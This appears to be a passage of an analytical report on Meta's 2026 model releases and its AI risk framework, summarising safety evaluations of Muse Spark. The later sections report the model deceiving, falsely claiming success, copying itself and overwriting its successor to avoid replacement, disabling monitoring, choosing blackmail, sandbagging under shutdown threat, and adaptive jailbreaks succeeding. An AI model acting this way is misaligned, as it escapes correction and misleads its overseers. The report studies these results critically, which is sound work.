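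Meta does not seem to be trying to earn as much as it can from each customer. Zuckerberg called other labs' pricing "very extreme", and *Meta Sparks A Price War* notes that Meta can subsidise its models with advertising revenue. But low prices also fit the commercial explanation, because a company that wants to take customers from its rivals would charge little.

### What Meta opened and what it kept

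Meta released the weights of Glimmer, a 30-billion-parameter model that can run on a personal computer, under an Apache licence that lets anyone use, alter and sell it. Glimmer performs well for its size. Artificial Analysis found that it beat Google's similarly sized Gemma 4 31B on several measures and scored 24% on a test of tool use in banking, compared with 18% for Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite. Two months later, Meta released Wonder, its best model, without its weights. Judging from these two releases alone, Meta's policy seems to be to release the weights of small models and charge for access to the most capable ones.

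According to dev.ua's *AI should be in everyone's hands*, Meta released Glimmer alongside an essay in which Zuckerberg warned against concentrated control of AI, and said the same day that it would open Muse Spark 1.2 in the coming weeks. It did so on 15 October, a little over nine weeks later. PyTorch's *Muse Spark 1.2 Is Now Open Weights* (2026) confirms that Muse Spark Open is Muse Spark 1.2.

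Muse Spark Open is far larger than Glimmer, with 816 billion parameters, of which it uses 42 billion for each token. At one byte per parameter, its weights take up 816 gigabytes, so it can run on two Apple desktop computers with 512 gigabytes of memory each. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) says many developers can use it for free, though the licence limits commercial use. The title's claim covers only American models. Twelve days later, Artificial Analysis listed two Chinese models, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and GLM-5.3, as the leading open-weight models.

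This release makes Wang's April explanation harder to accept as it stands. Version 1.2 was considerably more capable than the model he had called unsuitable, so capability alone can't have been the obstacle. Meta says it gave Muse Spark Open additional safety training and that the model met the company's thresholds for release. That may have been enough, but users can undo this training too, and the release came with software support for further training.

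The timing fits both explanations. Meta released the weights of version 1.2 three days after launching Wonder, when version 1.2 was no longer one of its best models. A company would wait until then whether it wanted to protect its sales or to see how people used the model before releasing weights it could not take back.

The safety case is stronger for Wonder. Pogorelec reports that Meta could not rule out a high risk of chemical and biological misuse without safeguards, and people can remove safeguards from a model they download. Other choices look more commercial. Meta could monitor Wonder Full through its API as it does Wonder, yet it reserves the stronger model for Muse Code subscribers, perhaps to attract them or to save computing power. The commercial limits on Muse Spark Open would not stop someone who meant to misuse it. Safety probably affects how Meta prepares a model for open release,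 but business interests influence which models it opens, and when, at least as much as safety does.

Withholding Wonder also protects the public less if other developers publish models of similar ability. In October, the Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 46 on the Intelligence Index, two points more than Wonder scored in November. Kimi's weights were not yet out, but Artificial Analysis already counted it as an open-weight model.

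## How Meta assesses danger in the lab's models, and what its leaders say

Meta relied on its own judgement of how dangerous the models were, both when Wang called Muse Spark unsuitable for open release in April 2026 and when the company published the weights of version 1.2 in October. Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, dated 7 April 2026, the day before Muse Spark came out, sets the rules for that judgement. It covers three kinds of catastrophic risk: chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, and loss of control, in which people can no longer direct, modify, contain or shut down an AI system and cannot feasibly regain the ability.

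The rules apply to any model that is likely to be more capable in one of these areas than Meta's existing models or the most advanced ones, or that took at least 10^26 calculations to train. The framework covers a catastrophic outcome only if people could not already cause it without general-purpose AI, and if the harm would be immediate or irreparable. Meta leaves other catastrophic harms, such as gradual ones, to its other safety processes.

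### From threat scenario to release decision

Meta starts with an outcome it wants to prevent, such as the spread of known biological weapons to people with little training. Its staff, sometimes with outside experts, work out threat scenarios, which are chains of events that could lead to that outcome. They then list the abilities a model would need to help bring these about and choose tests for those abilities. They usually test a version without safeguards, and may train it not to refuse, so they can estimate the most the model could do.

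Meta's rules for turning test scores into risk ratings are clearest for cyber risk. Meta begins with simple capture-the-flag exercises, in which the model must break into a small target and retrieve a hidden piece of text. If the model solves fewer than 75% of the exercises within ten attempts in every category, Meta rates its cyber risk "moderate or lower". If it reaches 75% in any category, Meta provisionally rates the risk "high" and moves on to harder tests. The high rating stands if, for example, the model takes over a corporate-sized network from start to finish without setting off standard alarms, or writes a working exploit for a critical flaw in popular software.

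The chief AI officer and the director of alignment and risk assign the rating, which determines what safeguards the model needs. Staff then attack the safeguards and estimate how much risk remains with them in place. For a closed model they consider attackers who can only send it prompts, but for open weights they must also consider attackers who train the model further. Either official can ask for more tests or more safeguards. In one passage Meta gives both officials the power to approve a release, but in another it requires the approval of the chief AI officer, Wang, who also leads TBD Lab.

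### What changed from the 2025 framework

The 2026 framework, which replaced the Frontier AI Framework of February 2025, added loss of control to the risks Meta assesses and changed what the company must do at each rating.

| Risk before safeguards | What the rating means in 2026 | Response in 2025 | Response in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critical | Further development could substantially contribute to a threat scenario, or release could uniquely enable one and safeguards can't prevent it in the planned setting | Stop | Continue only with safeguards that bring the risk down to moderate or lower |
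| High | Release could substantially contribute to a threat scenario | Do not release | Release only with safeguards that bring the risk down to moderate or lower |
| Moderate or lower | The model has relevant abilities but could not substantially contribute | Release | Release |

Under the 2025 version, Meta mainly assessed whether a model would "uniquely enable" a threat scenario, which it now defines as being an essential controlling factor in it. To "substantially contribute", a model need only be a material factor. A model can meet this standard even if several rivals would be equally helpful to an attacker, so Meta should now rate more models as high risk. But a high rating also restricts Meta less than it did, because Meta may proceed at every risk level if its safeguards are good enough, as the company confirms in its change log.

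There is a reasonable case for this, because staff would be under great pressure not to give a high rating if it always blocked a release. But the decision now depends much more on whether the safeguards work, which is harder to measure than what a model can do.

The critical level is hard to interpret. Meta can rate a model critical because no safeguard would remove the risk in the planned setting, yet it may still release the model if safeguards remove the risk. Presumably the company would first have to change the setting or wait for better safeguards. Meta also promises to protect a critical model's weights only as far as is "technically feasible and commercially practicable", and it does not attach this condition to the high level.

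### Muse Spark and chemical and biological weapons

Meta's *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report*, dated 28 April 2026, came out almost three weeks after the model. On a test of practical virology, Muse Spark answered 49.7% of questions correctly, well above the experts' baseline and level with GPT-5.4. Knowledge of virology is also useful in ordinary medicine, so Meta and the consultancy Faculty also built 44 tasks around bottlenecks, the steps where an attacker would be likely to fail without help. Experts wrote a marking scheme for each task. Meta called a model "possibly enabling" if its answers earned at least half the points on average, and "likely enabling" at 70%.

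Without its safeguards, Muse Spark was at least possibly enabling on 10 of 15 chemical tasks, 8 of 16 biological tasks and 12 of 13 tasks on planning and carrying out an attack. The corresponding counts for the strongest open-weight model in the comparison were 8, 9 and 12. Meta concluded that it could not rule out a substantial contribution and rated the risk high. The new standard probably affected that rating, since it is hard to see how Muse Spark could have "uniquely enabled" an attack when a model that anyone could download did about as well.

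The exact scores are uncertain. Meta gave the models no tools for these tasks, which probably made them look less capable than they would be in use. The experts disagreed about which mistakes would ruin an attack, so Meta left those mistakes out of the published results. It also used the strongest open-weight model to grade all the answers, including that model's own. These problems give little reason to think a high rating was too cautious.

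Besides training the model to refuse, Meta added systems that deter persistent misuse and look for suspicious patterns over time. The Meta AI assistant, which runs on Muse Spark, refused 98.0% of the 501 prompts in BioTIER, a biosecurity test, compared with 95.4% for Claude Opus 4.6 and 74.7% for GPT-5.4. When Meta disguised the prompts with five well-known tricks, the assistant refused at least 92.6% of them under each trick. The framework's example of an acceptable result is an 80% refusal rate for plain requests and 40% under attack.

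All five tricks used fixed templates, but a determined attacker would adapt. Meta tried adaptive attacks in a separate test of 202 varied harmful requests. It began with simple attacks and ended with a language model that changed its approach over several turns of conversation. By the end, the attacks had succeeded on 44.6% of the requests to Muse Spark and 52.0% of those to the assistant's thinking mode, compared with 31.7% for Claude Opus 4.6. Meta found that the assistant's product instructions had made it more willing to comply, and rewriting them had lowered its figure from 63% to 52.0%.

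Meta left tests of adaptive attacks on its chemical and biological safeguards for future work. Its published results show that the assistant resists direct requests and familiar tricks, but not that it would resist an attacker who keeps adjusting their approach. Monitoring might catch such a person, but Meta keeps the details secret so that attackers can't work around the monitoring.

### Cyberattacks

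Muse Spark solved 79.0% of the 40 exercises in Cybench, a public set of capture-the-flag problems, within ten attempts, a score high enough to require the harder tests. Irregular, an outside security company, ran 37 private challenges and gave the model 20 attempts at each. Muse Spark solved 19 of the 27 that tested a single skill and none of the 10 that required a complete attack across several machines. It broke into some of the networks but could not move from one machine to the next.

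CyberGym tests whether a model can trigger a flaw in real software when given a description of it. Muse Spark succeeded 43.5% of the time, and Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded 66.6% of the time. Meta rated the cyber risk moderate or lower. The evidence for that rating is good on network attacks, because an outside company tested almost exactly the capability the framework covers. It is less direct on software flaws, because triggering a flaw is only part of writing a working exploit.

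### Loss of control

Meta assesses whether a model could defeat two protections, testing before release and monitoring afterwards. Most of the ways people could lose control of an AI system would involve getting past these protections, and Meta does not try to list them all.

One danger is that AI could speed up AI research until new abilities appear faster than evaluators can check for them. Muse Spark solved 42.9% of a set of software problems that take a person more than an hour, below the roughly 50% that Meta treats as a warning sign. It earned a medal in 15.8% of machine-learning competitions, far below Meta's marker of 60%.

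To test monitoring, Meta used SHADE-Arena, in which a model has to do an ordinary job while secretly doing a harmful one. Muse Spark completed both in 36.2% of runs without a monitor and 8.8% with one. When the monitor could also read the model's reasoning, the figure fell below 2%. Muse Spark was poor at doing both jobs together, often finishing the harmful one and abandoning the ordinary one.

Tests of the model's tendencies were less reassuring than tests of its capabilities. Apollo Research, an outside group that studies deception in AI, found that Muse Spark misled people or concealed things in 8% of runs on average, without strong pressure to do so. On impossible coding tasks, it falsely claimed success in up to 30% of runs. When Apollo gave it a strong goal and let it discover that its developers planned to replace it, Muse Spark often copied itself to another server and overwrote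 its successor. In a similar set-up, it tried to switch off its monitoring at "significant rates", according to Meta, which didn't give a number.

Meta's own results on a test called Agentic Misalignment support the same conclusion. The model plays an email agent in a fictional company, and only a harmful act, such as blackmail, will protect its goal or stop the company from replacing it. Muse Spark took the harmful action in 47.7% of cases, while GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 never did. The framework's example of an acceptable limit is 50%. Given Meta's margin of error, which puts the rate between about 43% and 52.5%, the company could not be confident that the true rate was below that limit.

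That limit applies only to models that have reached certain levels of ability, and Muse Spark could not act as an independent agent in this way within the Meta AI assistant. The scenarios were also artificial and gave the model no harmless way to reach its goal. Meta had grounds to rate the risk moderate or lower, mainly because the model lacked the skill and opportunity to do much harm. Those grounds would not necessarily hold for a more capable model with more freedom to act.

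### Did the model know it was being tested?

These results are less informative if a model behaves differently when it recognises a test. Researchers call this recognition evaluation awareness. Apollo found more of it in Muse Spark than in any model it had examined before. The model often described scenarios as alignment tests, sometimes named Apollo, and said that being tested was a reason to behave well. Apollo warned that this made it hard to tell genuine good behaviour from an attempt to pass.

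Meta then searched the model's written reasoning for signs that it suspected it was being tested. These appeared in an average of 17.6% of samples across public tests, but in only 1.0% on Meta's unpublished ones. The difference may be because Muse Spark had read about the public tests during training, or because Meta's tests were more realistic. A model can suspect a test without writing it down, so the true rates may be higher.

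Meta emphasised that awareness was associated with a significant change in behaviour on only 3 of 20 evaluations. This is less reassuring than it sounds, because the 20 include evaluations on which Meta found no awareness. On two of the nine evaluations with detailed results, only three samples showed any suspicion, far too few to reveal a difference. In all three significant cases, the model did better when it suspected a test. For example, it invented details of a missing image 14% of the time when it was suspicious and 32% when it was not. Meta acknowledged that harder images might explain part of such a gap. The most encouraging result was on deception, where hundreds of samples showed suspicion and the model rarely deceived whether or not it suspected a test.

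A model could also hide dangerous abilities by deliberately doing badly on tests, which is called "sandbagging". Meta checked for this mainly in chemistry and biology. Muse Spark almost never mentioned that it was being tested in those subjects, but its accuracy fell by about two to four percentage points when Meta warned it that high scores could lead to restrictions or shutdown. The drop was significant on two of six sets of questions.

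Meta had already rated the chemical and biological risk high, so hidden ability there would probably not have changed the rating. Deliberate underperformance would matter more in the cyber tests, where Meta relied on low scores to rate the risk moderate. When asked, Muse Spark identified 36% of the cyber tests as evaluations, but Meta did not test whether the model would underperform on them under pressure.

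### Contemplating, version 1.1 and Wonder

Meta reran only some of the tests for the multi-agent Contemplating mode. Meta's *Muse Spark Contemplating Safety & Preparedness Report* (2026) gives the mode the same ratings as Muse Spark. The extra reasoning raised the score on a test of knowledge about human pathogens from 55.7% to 60.9%, while refusals on BioTIER fell from 98.0% to 95.4%. Meta did not repeat the practical hacking tests, on the grounds that users could not connect the mode to the tools an attack would need. This is sensible for a chat service, but the results would not apply to a version with such tools.

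Version 1.1 was a bigger change because developers could connect it to their own tools. Meta's *Muse Spark 1.1 Evaluation Report* (2026) rates its risk before safeguards as high for cyberattacks as well as for chemical and biological weapons. The model solved 92.9% of the Cybench exercises on the first attempt, up from 65.4%, and its CyberGym score rose to 59.0%. It still rarely completed a full attack, succeeding in 0.5% of attempts on Irregular's multi-machine scenarios, and it wrote working exploits for only 5 of 869 known flaws. Meta called the high rating conservative, and these results support that.

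The new version also behaved much better in tests of the areas where the first Muse Spark had been weakest. Its rate of harmful actions on Agentic Misalignment fell from 47.7% to 1.1%. On one benchmark for prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in the material an agent reads, the attack's success rate fell from 11.9% to 0.7%. But Agentic Misalignment is a public test, and the first Muse Spark was especially likely to recognise when it was being given one, so it's unclear from the score alone how much of the change would carry over to real use.

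Meta kept the loss-of-control rating at moderate or lower, although version 1.1 was much better at finding and getting around limits in its computing environment. Its average success rate on a test of this skill rose from 29.3% to 55.1%, close to the rates for Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. In October, Meta reached the same finding on chemical and biological risk for Muse Wonder as it had for the earlier models.

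### Who does the testing

MSL's preparedness, red teaming and alignment team wrote the safety reports with an AI security team at Meta. Both teams are somewhat separate from the people who build the models. Meta keeps certain tests from the staff who train the models, so that nobody can tune a model to pass them. An internal governance group reviews how the company manages risk, and the board oversees compliance.

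But the evaluators are not independent of TBD Lab's leader. The director of alignment and risk works under Wang, the chief AI officer, who supervises the assessment, controls its resources and has the final say on whether his own lab's model is safe enough to release. When Meta published the framework, it was still developing a procedure that would let employees report breaches anonymously and protect them from retaliation. Wang would be among those who receive the reports.

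Outside testers provide a partial check. Meta could not choose in advance what Irregular and Apollo would find, and it published several of their findings that reflected badly on Muse Spark. But none of the testers could block a release, and Meta decided how much of their work to include in its own reports.

### Zuckerberg and Wang on who should have control

Zuckerberg and Wang have stressed different dangers. In the August 2026 essay that accompanied Glimmer, Zuckerberg argued that safety depends on power being widely shared. In an essay of 22 November, Wang doubted that humans could control unconstrained recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build more capable AI systems, which then do the same.

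The two views are partly compatible, since someone can want many people to have powerful AI and also want limits on how AI develops itself. But sharing power works best against a company or government that has too much of it, and does less about a system that nobody controls. Publishing weights adds to the tension because it gives more people access to a model while reducing the developer's control over it.

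The framework comes closer to addressing Wang's concern. Meta tests whether a model can do the work of one of its senior research engineers, and it watches for signs that AI progress is speeding up, such as models mastering new benchmarks in several fields within six months of publication. The critical rating also covers danger that arises during development, before any release, which matters because self-improvement could begin inside the company. Meta promises to regularly assess the risks of using its models internally and to give the authorities summaries "as appropriate".

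Meta would further analyze any model that crossed these thresholds and could continue developing it if the company judged the safeguards sufficient, so the thresholds do not ban recursive self-improvement.
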